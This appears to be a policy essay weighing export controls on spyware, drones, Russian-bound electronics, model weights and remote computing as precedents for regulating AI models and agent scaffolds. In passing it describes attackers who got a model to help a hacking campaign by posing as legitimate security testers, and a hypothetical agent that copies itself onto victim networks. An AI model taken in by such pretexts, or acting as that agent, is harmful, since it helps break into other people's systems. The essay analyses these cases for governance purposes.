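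2. The entry on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The first means working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and the second means exchanging information with those dealing with an attack.
3. The software entry excludes products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

None of these changes exempts penetration-testing tools as a category. Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments use the control to regulate the more advanced ones. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), published after the renegotiation, still found many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

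BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule puts the entries on the American control list, then removes the licence requirement for most customers through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. The exception covers the software, hardware and technology in the intrusion-software entries, and systems for monitoring internet traffic.

The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sorts customers by country and by whether they belong to a government. For intrusion-software tools it works roughly like this:

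| Customer | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a heavily sanctioned country, such as Iran | No |
| A government body in a country on any of several American lists of concern, such as China or Saudi Arabia | No, with narrow exceptions for Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus |
| A private company in a country that raises national security concerns or is under an American arms embargo, such as China | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the company is a bank, insurer, medical institution or American subsidiary |
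| A private company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Anyone in Germany | Yes |

"Government" here includes state research institutes, contractors acting for a ministry, and telephone companies in which the state holds at least 25 percent of the votes. It doesn't include banks, even state-owned ones.

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) gives the example of an American security specialist who is going to train a partner company's defenders in a country of national security concern. The exception covers the company's own staff. The specialist then learns that a few local officials will attend, possibly with technical consultants who work for their government. Sharing the same training material with these guests requires a licence.

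Whoever the customer is, the exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or a computer system without the owner's permission. BIS thus distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in by whether the owner gave permission, which the code does not show.

The new entries don't cover much of the commercial testing software on the market, because it encrypts its data or cracks passwords and BIS classifies such products under the older encryption entries. Exporters could therefore have avoided the limits of ACE by relying on the encryption exception. In May 2022 BIS added the same condition about unauthorised use to that exception, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*.

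### Licences, refusals and the spyware trade

EU governments reported between 7 and 25 licences or applications a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2022, according to figures collected by Bromley and Maletta. In 2017 they granted 16 licences and refused 13. In 2022 they reported 216 applications for mobile-phone interception equipment, but only 20 for intrusion-software systems.

It is hard to conclude much from these numbers because they don't show whether a licence was for police spyware or a testing tool, and only 14 member states supplied data for 2022. Some deals are obscure even to people who follow the trade. The owner of NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, said that Bulgaria and Cyprus had granted NSO export licences, but both governments denied it.

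A licence requirement also doesn't help if the government approves the sale. Greece admitted licensing Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Under EU rules, officials must consider the risk of repression, but the detailed guidance covers military equipment and doesn't explain the particular risks of spyware.

It is harder to establish whether companies moved to escape the controls. SIPRI's researchers found 43 spyware makers in 18 countries in August 2025, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. Italy and India are Wassenaar members, and Israel's law follows the current Wassenaar list, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Most known makers are therefore within reach of the list, although the researchers warn that they had fewer sources on China and Russia. The count doesn't show where the companies were based before.

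A group can also operate from several countries. When BIS put four companies linked to Predator on the Entity List in July 2023, it gave addresses in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. Spyware can move between EU countries without the licence needed to export it from the EU, so such a group may have some choice over which government to ask for an export licence.

In 2021 the European Union added a catch-all clause for surveillance tools that are not on its control list. It applies when a tool may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. As of March 2026, according to Bromley and Brockmann, there were no reported cases of a government or company invoking it. Member states can also impose their own licence requirements on unlisted tools. Five had done so by October 2024, and the law firm Wikborg Rein now counts ten. Britain has had more success with a broader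 clause that covers military, police and intelligence customers in embargoed countries, to which it added China. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that Britain had applied the clause to exports of several kinds of surveillance technology.

Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results", but they call for wider coverage and more consistent enforcement. The results they describe are mainly better records, refused licences and a legal basis for prosecution. These are real gains, but we can't tell from them whether fewer journalists have spyware on their phones. By contrast, Halim (2026) argues in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* that weak EU controls leave the trade largely unchecked.

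The trade has also become hard to trace from seller to buyer. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped connections among 435 entities in 42 countries. A sequel, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), identifies brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy because they connect the suppliers but are hard to see. A rule about users depends on the exporter having accurate information about who the user is, and a reseller can make that information useless.

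Governments are now adding voluntary measures. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, and 27 states had endorsed its code of practice by March 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that the United States joined them in backing guidelines for companies in November 2026, and that human rights groups thought these fell short.

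### Could the same rule work for scaffolds?

The precedent is weaker than it first appears, because a spyware vendor's surrounding program is expensive. Just Security notes that surveillance software takes a good deal of human labour and fairly extensive systems to put into operation, and that the drafters tried to distinguish it from mere exploits. They were controlling the part that a secret police agency would rather buy than build, whereas almost anyone can build a scaffold.

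The control list might already cover some scaffolds. A scaffold written specifically to build implants, deliver them and send them commands would fit the software entry, whether a person or a model chose the commands. A model fine-tuned only to write exploits would arguably fit too, as software specially designed for the generation of intrusion software. General-purpose scaffolds such as Codex would again not meet the "specially designed" test.

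A more capable agent could fall outside the control entirely. BIS says that a program that is itself intrusion software and also directs or delivers other intrusion software counts as intrusion software, which the entry does not control. This interpretation has little effect when an operator's control server is a separate product. But if an agent copies itself onto a victim's computer, hides there, and builds implants for the rest of the network, it acts as both implant and server, and BIS's interpretation would leave it uncontrolled. A rule for agents would need to drop this interpretation.

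For general-purpose scaffolds, a government would have to sort by user and purpose, as ACE does. This could work where a company sells an agent framework for security testing under contract. The vendor knows the customer's name and country, can ask whose network the customer plans to test, and can refuse to renew the contract if the answers are suspicious.

The control can't work in the same way for a free download, because the exception never comes into play. BIS confirms that the public-domain exclusion also covers software for controlling intrusion software. The policy extends beyond the US. *"Intrusion software" now export-controlled as "dual-use" under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013), a blog post written when the control was new, points out that the Wassenaar list exempts technology available to the general public. A spyware company has little interest in this exemption because it would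 have to give its product away, but agent framework developers routinely publish theirs.

If Congress removed the exclusion for agent frameworks, the website hosting the code would have to identify everyone who downloaded it, find out whether each person worked for a listed government, and judge what they meant to do. The rule would also be open to the free-speech argument from the Bernstein case.

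The company that hosts the model can better apply ACE's test about the owner's permission. Penetration testers normally have written permission from the client, so a provider could require proof of it before its model attacked anything. The provider would have to check that proof with the network's owner, because attackers may lie. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic reported, the attackers told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. The provider could check by asking the owner to place a code on the target's website, much as companies that issue web certificates do.

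Export law gives providers little reason to do this. BIS says that running testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is abroad, and that the EAR do not control hacking as a service. Bromley and Brockmann found that governments disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use software online, without downloading it, is an export. The 2021 rule applies to a vendor who ships a testing program to a Chinese ministry, but if online use is not an export, the rule may not apply to a vendor who lets the ministry log in and use the program.

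## Commercial drones and the electronics inside them

A small drone used for racing or filming weddings becomes a weapon once someone fits a cheap attachment for carrying explosives. Both armies in Ukraine do this on an enormous scale. Drones steered through video goggles typically cost a few hundred dollars each. At the end of 2023, President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million of them the next year, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, describe them as an alternative to conventional weapons when artillery shells were scarce.

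The attachment is too simple for any government to control, and the same drone may go to a photographer or a battalion. Governments have therefore tried to rate drones by their maximum capabilities, and to keep drones and their electronic parts away from military buyers.

### How far, and with how much on board

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers large drones as well as rockets. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) puts a complete rocket or drone in Category I, the most sensitive group, if it can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The regime's 35 members agree to refuse these exports except on rare occasions. A drone that can fly 300 kilometres but only with a lighter load belongs in Category II, where governments have more freedom to approve exports.

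In the annex, "capable of" means suitable for a purpose, whether or not anyone designed or adapted the item for it, so a company can't avoid the controls by showing that it built its drone to map forests. To calculate range, officials assume full tanks, the most fuel-efficient speed and height, no wind and a one-way trip, and they ignore outside limits such as the reach of the radio link. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, operators usually quote the distance a drone can fly and still get back. A drone that can go 160 kilometres out and return has a legal range of about 320 kilometres.

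Officials also have to consider whether a buyer could trade payload against range. The MTCR *Annex Handbook* (2017), a US government guide to applying the annex, explains that a user can take the aircraft well outside its maker's specifications by loading less fuel and more cargo, or the reverse.

Suppose a company sells a drone that carries 600 kilograms of fuel and 400 kilograms of cameras and radar, and can fly 1,200 kilometres. Its payload is 100 kilograms below the Category I threshold. A buyer who leaves out 100 kilograms of fuel can carry a 500-kilogram payload at the same take-off weight, if the airframe has room for it. Range falls roughly in proportion to fuel, so the drone can still fly about 1,000 kilometres, more than three times the Category I range threshold. Officials should therefore treat the drone as Category I even as sold.

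Some real aircraft are even closer to the threshold. Army Recognition lists China's Wing Loong II with an external payload of 480 kilograms and a range of 1,500 kilometres. On those figures, a buyer would need to trade only 20 kilograms of fuel for payload to reach 500 kilograms.

Until 2002 the members had no standard way to calculate a cruise missile's range, which caused a serious dispute over Britain and France's sale of the Black Shaheen to the United Arab Emirates. According to Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles*, the sellers calculated the range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres, while the United States calculated it at altitude, where the missile flies further, and got more than 400. The members then agreed on a method, but the Emirates still received the missiles in 2003.

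### Rating a model by its best scaffold

An official who applied the MTCR's method to AI would test a model in the best scaffold available, with a generous token budget, and ignore any sandbox or usage limit in the maker's own product. A developer could not lower the rating by shipping the model as a plain chatbot, just as a drone maker can't lower a drone's range under the rules by fitting a weak radio. The method would avoid the main weakness of the "specially designed" test, which is that it frees a model from control because ordinary products use it. A rule that did not name the scaffold and the budget would invite disputes like the one over the Black Shaheen.

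The calculation is much harder for a model, though. A drone's fuel and cargo share a fixed take-off weight, so an engineer can work out the possible combinations before it leaves the factory, but nobody can work out what next year's scaffold will add to a model. AISI's two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold would have made any earlier rating of that model too low. A rating could include a margin, like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest, but its size would be a guess. If the margin were too small for an open-weight model, the government could do nothing about the copies already abroad.

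Under the annex's own version of the see-through rule, a product that contains a Category I item is itself in Category I, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate the item. A model's weights would almost never qualify for that exception, because they can usually be copied.

The annex even lists something like a scaffold, namely software specially designed or modified to coordinate several subsystems of a Category I rocket or drone. But it exempts general-purpose software in the public domain, so a published scaffold such as Codex would fall outside this list too.

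### The American exceptions for drones

Competition has weakened the Category I rule. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes a series of U.S. proposals, beginning in 2017, to the other members to relax the rule for certain drones. In July 2020 the United States began, on its own, to treat some Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. BIS amended its rules to match, so that officials would judge applications for these drones case by case instead of under a policy of refusal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* gives the Reaper and the Global Hawk as examples of drones slow enough to benefit.

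In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports, which the MTCR doesn't cover. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an official saying the United States would become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. Reuters reported that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

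How dangerous this is depends partly on how easily a buyer could turn a drone into a cruise missile. Some experts have worried about that for 25 years, but two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, was more concerned that members might later use the same reasoning to relax the rule for missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues instead that the selective spread of American drones and missiles is "part of the solution", and calls for more radical reform.

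A capability threshold for AI models would come under the same pressure. Chinese labs already publish strong open-weight models, and American developers that lost foreign customers to these labs would soon ask for exceptions.

### China's controls on small drones

The MTCR's thresholds are far too high to cover the small drones that have changed the war in Ukraine. China makes most of these drones, and its Ministry of Commerce has restricted exports since September 2023. It required licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and temporarily for some of the more capable consumer drones. It also banned companies from exporting any other civilian drone that they know is for military purposes. A year later the ministry dropped the temporary control on consumer drones and revised the list of parts, but kept the ban on exports for military use.

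That clause is wider than the American and European catch-all clauses for ordinary military uses, which apply only to certain destinations. It also bans the exports outright, so an exporter with a military customer cannot apply for a licence. But it depends on what the exporter knows. A company that sells 50 quadcopters to a foreign distributor may not know where they will end up, and the distributor has good reason not to say. Both armies in Ukraine have continued to use Chinese drones and parts.

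A clause like this would be simple to write for AI models, but for published weights it would have the same gap as the American and European clauses.

### Cheap electronics in Russian weapons

The export controls on Russia are a much better test of whether governments can keep cheap parts from a military buyer, because researchers have followed the trade in detail. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other countries restricted exports of components Russia needs for its weapons. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the European Union, Britain and Japan on the Common High Priority List of 50 categories of goods, each with a customs code. BIS published the list to warn companies that these goods may be illegally diverted to Russia.

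Many of the goods are ordinary electronics. By January 2024 Ukrainian investigators had identified 2,797 foreign parts in Russian weapons. US-based companies accounted for 72 percent of them and Chinese companies for 4 percent.

The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has tracked the trade since 2022. Its two *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* reports from 2026 (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026; Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) show that the results varied widely between groups of goods.

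| Group on the list | Contents | What happened after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong became the main source, but supplies barely matched what the Netherlands alone used to send |
| 2 | Radio, satellite navigation and passive components | Some Western network equipment probably arrived through Kazakhstan; suppliers outside China charged Russia less than the world price |
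| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | Imports from India surged in 2024, then collapsed |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts | Russia found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and imports probably fell little |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing circuit boards | Russia pays well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, mostly from China and at very high prices |

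Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the total value of these imports was down by more than half for an extended period. The institute's earlier study, by Bilousova and colleagues, found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell by only 10 percent, from an average of $1.04 billion a month before the controls to $932 million a month from January to October 2023. That study used an earlier version of the list, with 45 categories.

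The two estimates come from different records. The 2024 study used Russian customs data on individual shipments, which became incomplete after 2023. The 2026 reports use other countries' reported exports to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no such figures, and Risinger and colleagues suspect that the figures from China and Hong Kong are too low. The actual value therefore probably fell by less than half.

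The baseline for the 10 percent fall in imports includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was stockpiling before the invasion and imports averaged $1.59 billion a month. Without that quarter, the average before the controls is about $890 million a month, slightly less than in 2023. But dollar figures don't account for price increases. If prices rise by 50 percent and spending falls by 10 percent, the buyer gets 40 percent fewer parts.

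### What the controls stopped, delayed and made dearer

The controls stopped most direct trade. By 2023, only 4.8 percent of the battlefield goods sent to Russia were shipped from countries that had imposed controls, but at least 43.9 percent were products of companies headquartered in those countries and reached Russia through intermediaries. Sellers in mainland China and Hong Kong handled more than two thirds of the trade. Ukrainian experts who took captured weapons apart saw no clear sign that Russia had replaced advanced Western components with Russian or Chinese ones.

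China's share of the supply has since grown from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75 percent. China produces much of this itself, but probably not the processors and similar chips. Hong Kong took over the Western share of those, so Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of them are still Western and take a longer route.

The controls delayed most goods only briefly. Russia's imports of battlefield goods fell by 45.5 percent between March and July 2022, but were back at their pre-control average from August to December. Integrated circuits are the main exception in the 2026 reports, because Russia never fully replaced its Dutch suppliers.

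Pressure on intermediaries worked best when it reached their banks. In a typical month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of group 3.A goods from India. By August 2024 monthly purchases had reached $137 million. The US Treasury had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association that July, with a thinly veiled threat to banks that handled payments for such trade, and in September purchases fell to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the threat, which was credible because a December 2023 executive order allowed the United States to sanction foreign banks. The same order had no immediate effect on the prices China charged.

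Higher prices are the clearest lasting effect. Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola found in *From sanctions to price surges* (2025) that prices of sanctioned goods rose even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, but by 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to the Moscow Times' report on the study, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). In an example from Fortune (2025), Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, so each one cost about twice as much.

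The KSE Institute's figure for China is even higher. In 2025 Russia paid about four times what China's other customers paid for goods in the same categories, a premium of about 300 percent. Russia already paid more than other customers before the war, perhaps because it bought better versions, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. Across all suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war and has recently declined. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such figures depend heavily on how one groups the goods and treats extreme prices, and they don't claim that the controls caused the premium.

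Other economists disagree about how much damage this did. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that countries that did not impose sanctions fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of strategic products. But *Trade sanctions*, a study published by the Bank of Finland that combines customs records with Russian companies' accounts, finds "far-reaching adverse effects". Both can be right, since a factory may eventually get its parts but lose time and money in the process.

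Russian weapons production kept growing. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and about 115 a month by the end of 2023. Russia might have made more without the controls, but no one can measure how many more.

### Parts run out and copies don't

An export control that stops only some chip shipments still reduces the number of missiles Russia makes. A missile destroys its chips when it hits something, so a factory that makes 115 missiles a month needs 115 new sets every month. Russia pays the higher price each time, and every order gives a customs officer or a cautious bank another chance to stop it.

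A group that wants a model's weights needs only one copy, so a control that blocks nine attempts in ten would restrict it less than it would restrict a buyer of chips. If Russia places ten equal orders for chips, it can expect to receive about a tenth of what it wanted. Ten separate attempts to obtain the weights would give the group a 65 percent chance of getting at least one copy. It could then run the model on as many machines as it can afford and pass it on to others, and later price increases wouldn't affect it. Open-weight models and published scaffolds are free to copy from the start.

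The pressure on Indian banks has no equivalent for AI models that are free to download, because downloading them involves no payment. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a control was working. The KSE Institute could track Russia's imports because customs officers record each shipment under a code, but no one keeps such records for files.

Bilousova and colleagues recommend that companies concentrate on the first sale to a distributor, because goods become harder to trace with each resale. The equivalent step for an AI model is the decision to release its weights.

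Some of what an agent needs does have to be replenished. An agent uses computing time for as long as it works, which is one reason governments control chips. A copied model also falls behind newer ones, so a group that wants to keep up has to get a newer copy every few months. Rented access is the closest match to the supply of electronic parts, because the customer needs the provider for every task and the provider can refuse.

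## The 2025 US control on model weights and the 2026 rule on remote computing

An agent needs only one copy of a model's weights and computing power for as long as it runs. The United States has tried to control both. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced models on its control list, but it never enforced the control. In November 2026 it removed them from the list and restricted the computing power that data centres abroad can supply to companies from China and some other countries.

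### Entry 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled model weights under entry 4E091. The entry covered any model trained with 10^26 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic) whose developer had not published the weights. The licence requirement applied to every country. China's draft controls of October 2026 include a matching threshold.

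BIS chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Rivals can often look up a model's design or work it out, but they need thousands of advanced chips for several months to train their own weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards more easily.

The entry's effect depended on where the recipient was headquartered. The rule favoured companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An American developer could have stored its weights on its own servers in India without a licence if it met certain security conditions. An Indian company that wanted a copy would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. The exception did not apply to servers in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

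The foreign direct product rule extended the entry to models trained abroad. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, even if the company finished the training on other chips.

BIS also added a red flag for cloud providers, number 28 on its list. It applied when a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a company whose parent was outside the favoured group, even if the company was an American subsidiary. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

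The entry did not cover open-weight models. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that for now the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. As a result, a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in India could still publish them for everyone.

Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal them. Officials would estimate how many training operations the most efficient published methods needed to match the best open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate needed no licence, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. AISI estimated in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. With that lag, the entry would have covered a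 leading model for less than a year, provided officials kept their estimates up to date. They would also have had to choose which scaffold to use when running the benchmarks.

### How the entry counted training

The count included the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting data. A technical note to the entry shows the arithmetic for a simple model with N weights. For each piece of training data, the model computes an output, which takes 2N operations, and then adjusts its weights, which takes another 4N. With D pieces of data, the total is:

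operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

The drafters foresaw that a developer might use a large model to generate training material for a small one. If more than 10 percent of the small model's training used unpublished material from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that material to the small model's training total. If the large model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the large model too.

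The rule was looser for people who build on open-weight models. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the operations estimated to match the best open model if that was higher, and keep the result private without coming under the entry. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24, so the allowance was at least 25 times what typical fine-tuning would need. Almost anyone who retrained an open model to work as an agent, or to attack networks, would have stayed within the allowance.

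The table shows how the entry would have treated several models if their owners wanted to send the weights to an Indian company. The table assumes that none of the closed models was weak enough to be exempt.

| Model | Operations | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same model after its developer publishes the weights | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tuned with 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^25 | No |
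| Small closed model trained with 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from the closed model in the first row | More than 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, then privately trained with 2 × 10^25 more | 1.1 × 10^26 | No |
| Closed model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, running in a good scaffold | 2 × 10^25 | No |

### The fivefold gap

The last row of the table is the main weakness of a threshold based on training. A scaffold doesn't change the weights, so it adds nothing to the count, however much it adds to what the model can do. The compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of training computation, gives the size of the gap. If a scaffold is worth a fivefold increase in training, then:

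2 × 10^25 operations × 5 = 10^26 operations

On tasks where that gain holds, a scaffolded model trained with a fifth of the threshold compute performs like an unscaffolded model at the threshold, and its developer could have exported it without a licence. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains larger than fivefold, but their estimates are from 2023, and nobody has measured the equivalent gain for current models.

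BIS warned in its rule that someone with direct access to weights might "develop AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks". But the entry counted only training computation, so it left out the extra computation that scaffolds such as LATS use while an agent works.

To allow for a fivefold gain, BIS would have had to lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25. It had already explained that a lower threshold would not work because models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were in use worldwide, and foreign developers supplied some of them. A safety buffer like the one Davidson and colleagues suggest would therefore have covered mostly models that buyers could get elsewhere.

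### Why count operations at all?

The count had a practical advantage over any test of capability. Developers of advanced models set a budget of operations before training begins, so they know well before release whether they will need a licence. Two laboratories that apply the formula to the same model should get nearly the same answer, whatever scaffold they use, whereas a developer could lower its score on a test of capability by choosing a poor scaffold. BIS called the count a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

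Scaffolds also improve stronger models. If a scaffold helps two models as much as five times the training compute would, the one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations performs like one trained with 10^26, and the one trained with 10^26 performs like one trained with 5 × 10^26, so the model above the threshold is still ahead. Better models may even gain more, as they did in early 2024, when SWE-agent helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than it helped the open models of the time.

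This defence works if the purpose is to stay ahead of China, because the threshold still separates the strongest models from the rest, but it is weak if the purpose is to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of danger. An agent that can break into a bank's network is just as dangerous to the bank when a better agent exists. BIS wanted to protect the American lead, but it also justified the threshold by arguing that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. A smaller model that reaches the same level of danger with a free scaffold defeats this second purpose. Counting operations is probably more useful for deciding which models officials should test than for deciding which ones are safe to export.

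### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. American companies and allied governments had objected to the rule, mostly because of its limits on chips. The formal repeal took another eighteen months. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports.

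The delay left exporters in an awkward position because 4E091 was still on the control list. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the press release that had announced the end of enforcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that an older rule stayed in force throughout. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going.

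A rule published on 19 November 2026 formally repealed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Nobody ever had to comply with 4E091, so there are no licences, refusals or cases of evasion from which to judge how well it would have worked.

### The May 2025 guidance on training

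On the day it announced the end of enforcement, BIS also published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training could help arms-embargoed countries and Macau with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the statement applied the existing catch-all clauses to chips for AI training. It created no new control. For example, a supplier would need a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia if it knew the data centre would use them to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency. Hughes Hubbard, a law firm, notes that the guidance also covered the companies that run such data centres. BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a dangerous model even if the company had broken no American rule.

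WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argues that guidance of this kind still gives exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement, because a company that has read the warning can't easily plead ignorance. But the exporter still has to find out what the model is for, and a customer training a general-purpose model may not have decided or may not say. The guidance also dealt only with training, so it would not have covered a group that downloaded a finished open-weight model and rented chips to run it as an agent.

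### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The new rule is based on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, instead of the harder question of what a model is for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers computing used for "training or running" advanced models, so it applies to agents while they are running.

The 2026 rule closes a gap that BIS had created. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent the same chips in another country. The separate question of whether access to a model is an export came up in June 2026.

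Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed, added up over all the chips involved. In the 2025 rule, BIS put the main cut-off for a single controlled chip at 4,800 units, so the limit equals 2,500 chips at that cut-off, or fewer if they are faster.

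Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that later starts serving such customers needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export. The de minimis rule does not apply, so chips remain under control after someone builds them into a foreign product. A server made abroad is therefore controlled because of the chips inside it, as airliners were because they contained the QRS-11.

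Data centres that already supplied this much computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption brings back some of the difficulty that the rule otherwise avoids, because a provider that relies on it has to know what its customer is running.

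A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. According to Morrison Foerster, chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier files reports. The government may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

Some of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of Chinese companies' earlier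 remote use of data centres contestable. Companies that had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 stand to benefit from that argument. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may still change.

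### Does a limit on computing limit the number of agents?

Every agent needs computing hardware to run on, no matter who wrote its scaffold or how its owner got the weights. A control on computing therefore still applies after a developer has published a model's weights, when a control on weights is useless. A computing provider can also cut off a customer that already has the weights and scaffold.

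But the scaffold affects how much an agent can do with a given amount of computing:

tasks per day = tokens the chips can process per day ÷ tokens used per task

A limit on chips doesn't limit how many tokens a group needs for each task. A group that cut its token use to 13 percent of its earlier level, as AISI did by improving its hacking scaffold, could attempt nearly eight times as many tasks with the same chips. The same limit may therefore restrict a group less if its scaffold is efficient, and it becomes looser whenever someone publishes a better scaffold.

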